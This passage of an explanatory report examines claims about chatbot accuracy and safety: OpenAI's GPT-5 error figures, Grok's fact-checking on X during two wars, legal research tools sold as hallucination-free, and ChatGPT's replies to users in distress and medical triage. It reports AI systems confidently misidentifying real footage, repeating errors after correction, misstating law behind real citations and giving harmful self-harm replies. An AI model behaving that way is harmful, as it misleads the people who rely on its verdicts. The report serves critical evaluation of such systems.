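The tests that were run only once show that chatbots still make many errors, which no developer denies, but they can't show whether the number is falling. States United's study most directly supports the claim that new chatbots make fewer errors, at least for ChatGPT. Oumi's test of Google's AI Overviews also supports it, because accuracy rose between two rounds with the same questions. The main evidence against it is the increase in false stories that NewsGuard found between 2024 and 2025. That increase may reflect fewer refusals and more web searches, but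 users who saw more false stories were still worse off.

None of these studies tested OpenAI's claim about GPT-5. Both of States United's rounds took place after the launch, so neither compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. NewsGuard's January audit used ChatGPT-5.2, a later version.

A lack of improvement on news questions would not show that OpenAI's figures were wrong either, because people use ChatGPT for many other things. Only about 10% of Americans report using chatbots to get news, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD). Anthropic told NPR that people asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude. Suppose that 3% of a chatbot's answers concern fast-changing news and that 40% of those contain an error, compared with 10% of its other answers. If a new model halves the error rate on the other answers and leaves the rate on news unchanged, the overall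 rate falls from 10.9% to about 6.1%. The developer could truthfully announce a 44% reduction in errors even though a journalist who tested only news questions would find no improvement.

Artificial Analysis avoids part of this problem by asking every model the same questions in its AA-Omniscience test. Even Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model in late 2026, did not correctly answer about a third of these deliberately hard questions. But models take the test without searching the web, so a good score doesn't show that a chatbot will find this year's registration deadline.

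To check OpenAI's claim properly, outsiders would have had to run GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5 on the same everyday questions, with web search enabled, and count the major errors. The launch made this harder because GPT-5 replaced both older models as the default in ChatGPT for signed-in users. Testers who had not already saved the older models' answers could no longer collect them there in the usual way.

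## Grok and other chatbots as fact-checkers

Users of the social network X can tag the chatbot Grok under a post and ask whether the post is true. Their questions are their own, unlike those in most tests of chatbots on the news, which researchers write. Elon Musk, who controls both X and Grok's developer, xAI, has encouraged users to check posts this way.

### Truth-seeking as an aim and as a claim

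In April 2023 Musk said he would build "TruthGPT", a "maximum truth-seeking AI", according to Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*. When Grok 4.5 came out in July 2026, he called it "maximally truth-seeking" compared with its competitors, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

Wrong answers can't refute this general aim, because a developer can aim for the truth and miss. The comparison with competitors would be testable if Musk named a measure. On one such measure, Artificial Analysis's knowledge test, The Decoder reported in March 2026 that Grok 4.20 had set a record with a hallucination rate of 22%. Gemini 4 Argon has since overtaken it. But models answer that test from memory, whereas checking a post usually means searching the web or examining an image.

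xAI has also made a claim with numbers. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) announced "significant reductions" in hallucinations, and VentureBeat gave the rates as 12.09% for Grok 4 Fast and 4.22% for the new model. That is a 65% reduction, by coincidence the same as OpenAI's figure for GPT-5, and xAI measured it in much the same way. It averaged the share of faulty claims in each reply, so a reply with one error in two claims counted as much as a reply with ten errors in twenty.

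In xAI's second test, FActScore, Grok writes biographies of 500 people. Its error rate fell from 9.89% to 2.97%. Neither test involved judging somebody else's post, so neither supports Musk's advice of 5 March 2026, in the first week of a war between Iran and the United States and Israel. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* reports that he told people to use Grok to "fact check and ask questions about any post". xAI's *Terms of Service* are more cautious, warning that output may contain "hallucinations" and may misrepresent real people, places or facts.

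### How people use Grok on X

Users have been able to tag Grok in replies on X since March 2025. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity's bot on X between February and September 2025. A revision in September 2026 lowered the count to 1.56 million, according to *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026). Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reported that "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X.

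A typical Grok reply reaches few people. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) reports a median of 44 views per reply across 169,137 exchanges from the first three months. A wrong answer can still spread when users repeat it. In August 2025 Grok misidentified a news agency's photo of a malnourished girl in Gaza as a picture of a Yemeni child from 2018. RTÉ reported that a French lawmaker who had shared the authentic photo then faced public accusations of spreading disinformation.

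### Agreement with professional fact-checkers

Renault and colleagues compared the bots' verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers. In the February 2026 version of their paper, which used 100 posts, Grok agreed with a fact-checker 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time, significantly more often than Grok did. Most of this gap disappeared in the September revision, which used 188 posts and three hired fact-checkers. Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

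Bobek and colleagues cited the earlier 54.5% figure without the human one, which makes Grok look much worse. It would be wrong to conclude that Grok errs on the other 45% of posts. As an illustration, suppose that each post has one right verdict out of three (true, false or mixed), that a fact-checker finds it with probability *p*, and that errors fall equally on the other two. If errors are independent, two fact-checkers agree with probability

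$$p^2 + \frac{(1-p)^2}{2}$$

An agreement rate of 59.3% then implies that *p* is about 75%. Even a bot that was always right would agree with a fact-checker only 75% of the time, and Grok's 57.9% agreement rate would mean it was right on about 73% of posts. Real errors are not independent, since one misleading source can lead several people and a bot to the same wrong answer, but disagreement among the fact-checkers accounts for much of Grok's apparent failure.

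On posts that both bots had rated, they gave the same verdict 52.6% of the time. On 13.6% of these posts, one bot said the post was true and the other said it was false, so at least one of them was wrong. A user who had asked only one bot would not have seen the contradiction.

Musk's politics do not seem to explain Grok's errors. Both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones, as did professional fact-checkers in earlier studies.

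### Grok's answers during two wars

Averages over all kinds of posts can hide poor performance on breaking news. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, studied Grok's replies from 12 to 15 June 2025, the first days of that month's war between Israel and Iran. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) reports that about 130,000 of Grok's posts were about the war and nearly half of those dealt with misinformation and verification.

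An AI-generated video that supposedly showed a wrecked airport in Tel Aviv had more than 6.8 million views. Users asked Grok about it 353 times and got 312 replies. Before a Community Note appeared under the post, 31% of the replies said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. (Community Notes are corrections written by X users, displayed only when raters who usually disagree find them helpful.) Grok's answer sometimes changed within a minute.

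Grok began citing the note within about a minute after it appeared and used it 67 times to call the video fake, though a few replies still treated the footage as real. Grok was also consistent on some claims. In each of more than 170 replies about a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent, it said it could not verify the story.

DFRLab says in its subtitle that its findings come from "over 100,000 posts", but it used those posts mainly to sort Grok's replies by topic. The 31% figure comes from a single video, which DFRLab chose because it had gone viral, so it is not an error rate for the whole conflict. It is good evidence that Grok's answers to the same question were unreliable. X did not respond when NPR (2025) asked for comment for its coverage of chatbots and the war.

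In the 2026 war, Grok also rejected real footage. RTÉ reported that Grok identified a genuine video of fires in drainage canals along a Tehran street as a 2017 wildfire in Los Angeles. X's head of product told Grok to revise its answer in light of a Community Note, but it repeated the mistake. Asking again would have exposed Grok's inconsistency over the airport video, but it would not have exposed this error. X did not respond to RTÉ either. These are individual cases, and ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that Grok sometimes answered correctly and cited professional fact-checkers in the same war.

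### Why fresh claims are harder

For an old claim, a chatbot often only has to find a published answer. *Althea* (2026) tested several tools on ten claims, and ChatGPT got all ten right, Google's AI Mode nine and Perplexity eight. An ordinary search for at least one of those claims turned up a verdict from the fact-checking site Snopes. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact's fact-checkers had already rated. It concluded that models need evidence selected for them, even when they can reason and search.

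In the first hours of a news event, nobody has selected the relevant evidence, so a search may find accurate reports that make a fake more believable. When users asked about an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, Grok concluded that the footage was authentic. It cited accurate CBS, CNN and Newsweek coverage of Iranian strikes, but none of that coverage was about the video.

Checking an image properly means finding its earliest copy and matching the buildings, signs and weather to a place and date. Grok's replies about the airport video placed it in Beirut, Gaza and Tehran, and some cited on-screen text that was not there. Answers can also vary from one request to the next, as Full Fact found even for stable civic questions in its October 2026 benchmark.

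### Full Fact's test before and after publication

Full Fact ran the most direct test of how much a published fact-check helps. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were investigating and put it to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models just before publishing their article and again afterwards. In five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors.

The 39 entries consist of 33 claims that at least one model got wrong before publication and six errors made afterwards. Of the 33 claims, 27 involved images or video, such as a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane. Grok was wrong on 23 of the 33 and ChatGPT on nine. The newest Gemini model, 3.1 Pro, was wrong on seven, and the two older ones on ten and eleven. Full Fact didn't publish the number of claims it asked about, so these counts can't give an error rate. But they suggest Grok was the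 least accurate of the five, if every model received every question.

After publication, models repeated their error on only five of the 33 claims, and some of the corrected answers cited Full Fact's article. Grok also made a sixth, new error. It stopped attributing an invented quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor. The improvement shows that chatbots can find and use a fact-check quickly, and that many of their right answers depend on a person having checked the claim first.

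OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used an API instead of the ordinary ChatGPT, and had given the models links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. The second objection matters because a model that can't open a link has no image to examine. Its reply should make that clear, but many of the recorded errors were confident identifications. Tagging Grok on X may work better than Full Fact's method, though DFRLab's and RTÉ's examples came from X.

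Google said that the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. Gemini 3.1 Pro made fewer errors than the older models, which supports Google's point about outdated models. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors. The fact-checks were online by then, so the result doesn't show how Gemini handles a new claim. X did not reply. Full Fact has an interest in showing that chatbots can't replace fact-checkers, but it listed every error, so readers can judge each one.

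All of these tests predate Grok 4.6, which SiliconANGLE covered in August 2026 in *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*. (xAI had changed its name to SpaceXAI in July.) NPR's August 2026 test of foreign propaganda was more favourable to chatbots in general, which avoided spreading falsehoods better than search engines did.

### What human fact-checkers achieve

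The people who write Community Notes are much slower than Grok and check far fewer posts. Wack and Warren took a 10% sample of requests to Grok from January and February 2026 and compared the answers with Community Notes on the same posts. Grok's median reply took 59 seconds. Of the 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about, only 3.3% ever displayed a note, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request.

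Human systems also rarely confirm that something is true. Among the posts that Grok rated either true or false, it rated 51.4% true, but X's rules bar the display of notes that support a post. Professional fact-checkers found only about 8% of the claims they checked to be true. Grok may be the only source of an answer for someone who doubts an accurate post, which makes mistakes like the one about the Tehran fires more harmful.

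The same data allow a rough test of Grok's accuracy, because only 5.7% of the posts that ended up with a note had one on display before the first request. X displayed a note calling the post misleading on 1.6% of the posts Grok rated true (about 160) and 7.0% of those it rated false (about 650), whether before or after Grok's rating. So when Grok gave a clear verdict and human raters settled on a correction, Grok called the post false about four times in five. In over a third of the cases where Grok and the note conflicted, the note objected to framing or a side detail, not to the central claim.

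That is a good result for a system that answers in a minute, but it probably overstates Grok's accuracy. It excludes mixed verdicts, and raters with different views may find it easiest to agree on the clearest falsehoods. AI also wrote some of the notes. Indicator reported that automated writers were producing about 18% of the notes rated helpful by January 2026. This is evidence that AI can write corrections people accept.

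Grok's answers are also difficult to check. Only 30.4% named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and the rest gave no evidence. A professional fact-check normally shows how its author reached the verdict. Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 fact-checkers, who saw AI tools as a support for their work and not a replacement. Fact-checkers have a stake in that view, but Full Fact's before-and-after results also support it.

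Grok may be reducing the supply of human corrections it relies on. Indicator reported a study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou that projected how Community Notes would have developed without Grok. In the three months after its launch, the numbers of contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell below the projection. Other changes at X could explain some of the shortfall. If Grok caused it, the bot could get worse at checking new claims even as the underlying model improves.

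## Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

A lawyer who cites cases or statutes that an AI tool invented can get into serious trouble. In 2023 a New York lawyer faced sanctions for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Later that year LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that dominate legal research in the United States, launched AI tools that they said would deal with this problem.

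### What the vendors promised

When LexisNexis launched Lexis+ AI in October 2023, it promised "hallucination-free linked legal citations" in the headline of its press release. In the text below, it said more cautiously that the product "minimizes the risk of invented content, or hallucinations". In a 2024 post, *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations*, the company called the citations "100% hallucination-free", but added that "our promise is not perfection" and that no such tool could be 100% accurate.

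Thomson Reuters launched AI-Assisted Research on its Westlaw database in November 2023. In the company's *Introducing AI-Assisted Research*, product director Erik Lindberg defined hallucinations as "responses that sound plausible but are completely false". He said "We avoid that by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw", though the same page told users to double-check every answer. LawNext's *Major Thomson Reuters News* (2023) quoted Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, as calling hallucination-free "a relatively low bar", because an answer can be wrong without containing anything made up.

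Casetext, a startup that Thomson Reuters bought in 2023 for $650 million, made the boldest claim. Its *AI and Machine Learning Experts* said that Casetext's engineers had instructed its assistant, CoCounsel, to answer from passages in a legal database or not at all, "leaving no opportunity for CoCounsel to hallucinate".

### Why retrieval reduces invention without ending it

All three vendors relied on *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a language model writes its answer from documents that a search has found, much as in Google's AI Overviews. The legal tools search a professionally edited collection of law rather than the open web.

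The model is less likely to invent details when it is given the text of a case. But Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, explain why this method is less dependable in law than in many other fields. Often no single document answers a legal question, because judges build up the law over many decisions. Search software also looks mainly for similar wording, and a very similarly worded case may come from another state or no longer be good law. The model can also mistake one side's argument for the court's decision, even when it has the right case.

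The researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. It wrongly offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real 2010 decision by a different judge. The search had probably retrieved the case because the judge's first name matched the surname of the plaintiff, William Luther.

### How the study worked

Magesh and colleagues, from Stanford and Yale, released their study as a preprint in May 2024 and published it in a journal in 2025. They declared no conflicts of interest, but noted that one of them, Christopher Manning, advises several AI companies. They preregistered the study, filing their questions publicly before running the tests, so they couldn't pick the questions that made the tools look worst. They later reworded a few questions, which made little difference to the results.

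There were 202 questions:

- 80 were general research questions, including some from practice bar exams.
- 70 depended on the place or date, such as questions on which federal courts disagree.
- 22 contained a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels.
- 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

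The researchers pasted each question into the products by hand and scored every answer themselves. An answer was *correct* if it was relevant and contained nothing false, even if it was only partly complete. A correct answer was *grounded* if its key statements cited legal documents that supported them and applied to the question, *misgrounded* if the citations did not support the statements, and *ungrounded* if there were no citations. The researchers then classed answers as *hallucinated* if they were incorrect or misgrounded, *accurate* if they were correct and grounded, and *incomplete* if they were refusals or ungrounded.

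This definition covers much more than invented cases. The scoring also depends on legal judgment. A fourth person scored 48 of the answers without seeing the original labels, and their labels matched the originals 85.4% of the time.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
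| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 45% |

The last column is derived from the other columns. Ask Practical Law AI, a second Thomson Reuters product, had about the same overall hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI only because it so often failed to give a complete answer.

With 202 questions, the 95% confidence intervals for the hallucination rate are about 12% to 23% for Lexis+ AI and 27% to 40% for Westlaw, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Answer length might explain roughly half of it. Magesh and colleagues point out that Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, which gave Westlaw more chances to make a mistake. If Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's and kept the same error rate per word, its hallucination rate would have been about 26%.

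Lexis+ AI and Westlaw tended to fail in different ways. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Westlaw often found relevant cases but misinterpreted them, and reasoning errors contributed to 61% of its hallucinations. All three legal products tested did better than GPT-4 without a database, which supports the vendors' claim that retrieval helps.

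### A wrong answer with a real citation

Lexis+ AI produced one answer stating that a Missouri law, House Bill 1606, made it a misdemeanor to sleep or camp on state-owned land without permission. The answer cited *Byrd v. State*, a real 2023 Missouri Supreme Court decision that discusses the law, but omitted that the court struck the law down in that decision.

In this example, the software retrieved the most important case on the subject, but the model apparently drew on the part of the opinion that describes the law and missed the part that gives the court's decision. Checking that *Byrd* existed would not have revealed the mistake. A lawyer would have had to read the opinion, which is much of the work that the tool was supposed to save.

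Westlaw marks cases that are no longer good law with a red flag, but this safeguard may make some of its AI tool's errors harder to catch. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool leaves flagged cases out of its citations. In several answers, it repeated a rule from an overruled case without naming the case, so the user saw no red flag showing that the rule was outdated.

### Did the researchers test the wrong product?

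The first version of the study covered Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, but not Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters objected that Ask Practical Law AI searches only a collection of how-to guides, checklists and articles, and was never meant for researching cases and statutes. The company had designed it to decline questions outside that collection.

The objection was a good one, because comparing Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI showed little about which company had the better research tool. LawNext added that the study had quoted Dahn as saying RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero", even though he was talking about the Westlaw product, which the researchers had not tested.

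But Thomson Reuters was largely responsible for the problem, because it had refused the researchers access to the Westlaw tool three times. According to Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial*, the company provided access in the days before publication, after seeing an advance copy. The researchers say they got it after the first results came out. Either way, access came too late for the first version, because they had finished testing the other products on 22 April.

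From 23 to 27 May, the study put the same questions to the Westlaw tool that Thomson Reuters had recommended. This tool was about twice as accurate as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated about twice as often. After this test, the objection that the study had examined the wrong product no longer applied to its main finding.

However, the extended results do not refute Dahn's "nearly zero". He went on to say in the interview that Thomson Reuters didn't often see "a made-up case name or a made-up statute". The study did not report a separate rate for such inventions, though there was at least one, a non-existent paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules.

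Lindberg's claim, "We avoid that," is harder to defend because he had defined hallucinations as plausible but completely false responses. According to one Westlaw answer, the Supreme Court had decided that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the loan money, but the court had decided the opposite.

### Thomson Reuters's 90%

In June 2024 Dahn replied to the extended study in a statement that Thomson Reuters published. He said that internal tests showed "approximately 90%" accuracy "based on how our customers use it", and that the study's lower result might be due to types of questions that customers rarely or never ask.

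Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions to test whether RAG had solved hallucination, and they acknowledge that the questions were not a sample of everyday use. The 33% figure is therefore not an estimate of the error rate a typical Westlaw customer would see. But unusual questions are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The tools were most accurate on the false-premise questions, which are the most unusual in the set, so removing them would probably have made the results worse. Hallucinations were also common on the general research questions, which are the main use for these products.

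The gap may also be smaller than it looks. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) compared the company's 90% accuracy figure with the study's 42%, but the study's figure counts only answers that were neither false nor incomplete. If Thomson Reuters counted only answers with errors as inaccurate, the comparable figure from the study would be 67%. The company did not publish its data, so outsiders cannot check how it counted.

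Even if the 90% figure is right, it is much weaker than Thomson Reuters's claim at launch. Customers had asked the tool more than 1.5 million questions by August 2024, so a 10% error rate would mean about 150,000 inaccurate answers.

### What "linked" meant

LexisNexis objected mainly that the researchers had "taken a wider position on what constitutes a hallucination", as its chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told LawNext. The company's promise covered only *linked* citations, which a user can click to open the document. If a citation had no link, LexisNexis had been unable to validate it.

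LexisNexis had included the word "linked" in its claim since the launch, before the study, and had equated hallucinations with invented content in its original press release. The study does not show that any linked citation led to a non-existent case, so the promise may well have been true in this narrow sense.

The narrow promise that linked citations are real does little to assure customers that the answers are correct. Magesh and colleagues observe that a tool could keep this promise by answering every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case. The *Byrd* citation would also satisfy it. Few customers who read "100% hallucination-free" would have understood that the answer beside the link could be wrong, and LexisNexis wrote in the same sentence of its post that the sources could be "relied upon with confidence".

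Thomson Reuters later made the best argument for a broader definition. Dahn's *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024) recommended the term "errors" instead of "hallucinations", because customers care at least as much about false statements drawn from real cases as about invented cases.

LexisNexis's other objections were weaker. Pfeifer said that the researchers had never contacted the company and that its own analysis showed a much lower rate of hallucination, but the article reporting his reply gives no figure. He also said that a new version released in late April had addressed many of the problems. The researchers had finished testing Lexis+ AI by then, so their results don't cover the new version, but his statement isn't evidence of how much better it was.

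LexisNexis publicized the parts of the study that suited it. On 1 June 2024, in the headline of *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024), it claimed that Lexis+ AI did so at "More Than Three Times" the rate of a Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI. The extended study, released two days earlier, showed an advantage of only about one and a half times over the Westlaw tool.

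### Changes in wording and later evidence

LexisNexis has since dropped "hallucination-free" from its best-known post on the subject. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* reports that the title now includes "Trustworthy Linked Legal Citations". In a later copy of the post, LexisNexis (2024) described the citations as "verified and reliable", and in the British version it promises only that all results have linked citations. By August 2025, LexisNexis (2025) said that no AI tool "can promise perfection" but that every linked citation came from a trusted source.

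Some of the new language is more honest, but no test could refute general assurances such as "trustworthy" and "courtroom-grade AI". LexisNexis's chief executive for North America explained the second slogan in LawNext's *LexisNexis* (2025). The slogan's six principles include authoritative content, citations that users can verify and strong security, but no error rate.

Thomson Reuters changed less on its website, where Lindberg's "We avoid that" was still online in August 2026. But Dahn wrote in his 2024 article that it would be "quite some time" before answers were completely free of errors, and that even at an error rate of 1%, lawyers would have to check every answer. He also said that Thomson Reuters had joined two groups developing benchmarks for legal AI, and predicted that no product would complete those benchmarks without errors.

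The products have changed considerably since the study. LexisNexis released its Protégé assistant in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters released a new CoCounsel that August, according to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). The 17% and 33% rates describe tools from the spring of 2024 and may not apply to either newer product.

Dahn's main defence was that errors do little harm when lawyers check the sources, and that a reference which does not support its statement is easy to spot. Magesh and colleagues think such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer has to read and understand the source to notice them. Dahn's defence therefore depends largely on whether lawyers do this and how long it takes. According to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), the law firm Paul Weiss spent nearly a year and a half testing a legal AI product without developing definite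 measures of its benefits, partly because checking the answers took so much effort.

In *U.S. v. Farris* (April 2026), a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer's office had prepared with CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. The cases it cited were real, but some of the quotations were false and some of the arguments were misleading. The brief would still have met the standard that LexisNexis set in 2024 for "hallucination-free" citations. The lawyer had left his staff to supervise the AI's work, and the court held that he was responsible and that citing real cases did not excuse him. One case doesn't show how often CoCounsel makes such mistakes.

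## Safety claims for ChatGPT and Grok

Judging whether a chatbot replied safely to someone in distress is harder than checking whether it invented a court case, because the judgment depends partly on who defines a safe reply. In October 2025, OpenAI published figures on such conversations with ChatGPT, and in January 2026 it launched ChatGPT Health. That same month, X said it had stopped Grok from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Outsiders tested all three products at around the same time.

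### OpenAI's figures for users in distress

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model with a new version of GPT-5. Three weeks later, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI reported that the update had cut undesired replies by 65% to 80%. A reply counted as undesired if it did not fully comply with OpenAI's own guides, which tell the model, for example, to avoid affirming delusions and to support users' relationships with real people. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal replies, rating the model's replies or advising on the method.

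OpenAI gave three kinds of evidence:

| Topic | Fall in undesired replies in live traffic, compared with August's GPT-5 | Fall according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Automated test score, August's GPT-5 | Automated test score, October's GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 42% | 50% | 97% |

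The jump from 27% to 92% is the most striking result and probably the least informative. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that language models graded these tests and that OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly. Selecting cases this way can by itself make a new model look better. As an extreme example, suppose two models each fail 10% of difficult conversations, independently of each other. A test made up only of the first model's failures would give the first model 0% and the second about 90%, even though neither is safer.

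The addendum also gives scores on two self-harm tests that already existed when OpenAI released the August version. The scores rose from 87% to 93% and from 81% to 89%, so failures fell by a little under half. This improvement is real, and more believable than the 90% fall in failures on the new mental health test. The update seems to have made the model slightly less accurate on factual questions, as its share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose from 49% to 52%.

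The clinicians' ratings are the best evidence of the three, because people other than OpenAI's staff and models judged the replies. The ratings covered 507 to 677 replies per topic. But the clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, and OpenAI reported the reductions in replies they marked as undesired without reporting how many there were.

### The campaign group's test of GPT-5

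Two weeks before OpenAI's report, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) published a test that seemed to show the opposite. CCDH is a non-profit campaign group that asks readers for donations in reports such as *Fake Friend* (2025). It sent GPT-5 and GPT-4o the same 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse. GPT-5 gave harmful replies to 63 and GPT-4o to 52, according to Landymore's *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds*.

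CCDH blamed safe completion, a training method that teaches the model to give as much help as it safely can instead of refusing outright. MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025) reported that CCDH also urged EU regulators to intervene.

OpenAI replied that CCDH had used the API instead of ChatGPT, and had tested GPT-5 before the October update. Both objections matter. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that in September OpenAI had begun testing a system that can switch a sensitive conversation to a different model partway through (quoted in Willison, 2025). A test through the API would miss that switch, which is why the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026), which audits chatbots for online harms, treats the API and the public chat window as separate systems.

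The sample was also small. GPT-5 gave harmful replies 9 percentage points more often than GPT-4o, but treating the replies as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 points lower to 22 points higher. CCDH's results therefore don't firmly establish that GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o, but they do show that both models, at least through the API, often gave replies that CCDH considered harmful.

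Another CCDH figure, the 99% in the headline of Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*, is easy to misread. It refers to how often GPT-5 kept a risky conversation going. That can be dangerous if the model offers more harmful detail, but a good crisis counsellor also keeps people talking.

OpenAI's October figures do not contradict CCDH's test, because the two concern different versions of GPT-5. The figures may even support CCDH's finding about the August version. On self-harm, OpenAI reported that October's GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o and 65% fewer than August's GPT-5. If both reductions had been measured on the same conversations, August's GPT-5 would have given about 37% more undesired replies than GPT-4o (0.48 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 1.37). This calculation is only suggestive, because one reduction came from clinicians rating hard cases and the other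 from live traffic. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing scores for August's GPT-5 and GPT-4o on the same test.

A later test by clinicians found a problem that OpenAI's report had not covered. As part of a larger study in January 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, gave ChatGPT Health 14 descriptions of patients with suicidal thoughts, each in 16 variants. The site's "Help is available" banner, which links to a US crisis line, appeared for only four of the 14 descriptions and with none of the 160 replies to the other ten (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*).

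The pattern made little clinical sense. For one patient who had a specific method in mind, the banner appeared all 16 times when the description covered only symptoms and history, but never when the researchers added normal laboratory results. The replies to this patient still recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the study counted as acceptable. OpenAI's figures for the text of replies could therefore be accurate even though the banner was unreliable.

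### Why outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's measurement

OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.05% contain signs of suicidal thoughts. A random sample of 100,000 messages would contain, on average, about ten with possible signs of psychosis or mania, far too few to detect a 65% fall in bad replies. Outside researchers cannot draw such a sample because only OpenAI sees ChatGPT's traffic. They can write their own prompts, as CCDH did, but nobody knows how closely those prompts resemble what people in distress type.

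Even OpenAI has trouble finding these conversations. Suppose that 100 of every million messages show signs of psychosis, and that a detector finds 90 of them but also flags one in every 1,000 of the rest. Only 8% of the roughly 1,090 flagged messages would show signs of psychosis, so most of the replies OpenAI then graded would be to people who were not in crisis. A small change to the detector could change the measured rate of bad replies even if the model stayed the same, and OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can greatly affect its numbers.

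OpenAI also writes the guides that define a good reply, trains the model to follow them and measures how well it does. This is a sensible way to improve a product, but it can't reveal mistakes in the guides. The clinicians' involvement reduces that risk, though their disagreement on roughly a quarter of replies suggests that a different group might have set a different standard.

The product has often changed by the time outsiders have designed a test. OpenAI warned in October that its future measurements might not be comparable with past ones. In 2026 it described further work on "safety summaries", which are meant to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. An outside test of that newer system could not confirm or refute the 65% figure.

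### ChatGPT Health and medical emergencies

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* announced a product that lets users connect medical records and fitness apps to ChatGPT. OpenAI said more than 260 physicians had commented on model outputs over 600,000 times, and that their work had shaped "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician". It described the result as "support that people can trust", but said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI gave no figure for how often the advice on urgency was right.

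Ramaswamy and colleagues supplied one. Between 9 and 11 January they entered 960 prompts into the ChatGPT Health website. The prompts came from 60 short case descriptions, each in 16 variants that changed the patient's race or sex, added a comment such as a friend's reassurance, or mentioned an obstacle to getting care. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency:

- A: stay at home and watch the symptoms
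- B: get an appointment in the coming weeks
- C: be seen in the next day or two
- D: go straight to an emergency department

Three physicians had set the right level for each case in advance, using clinical guidelines.

The study's best-known result is that ChatGPT Health *under-triaged* 52% of emergencies (33 of 64 replies), recommending level C care when physicians had chosen the more urgent level D. It also recommended too much care in 65% of the cases that patients could have monitored at home, though it sent none of those patients to an emergency department. Its accuracy was higher at the intermediate levels, at 93% for level B and 77% for level C.

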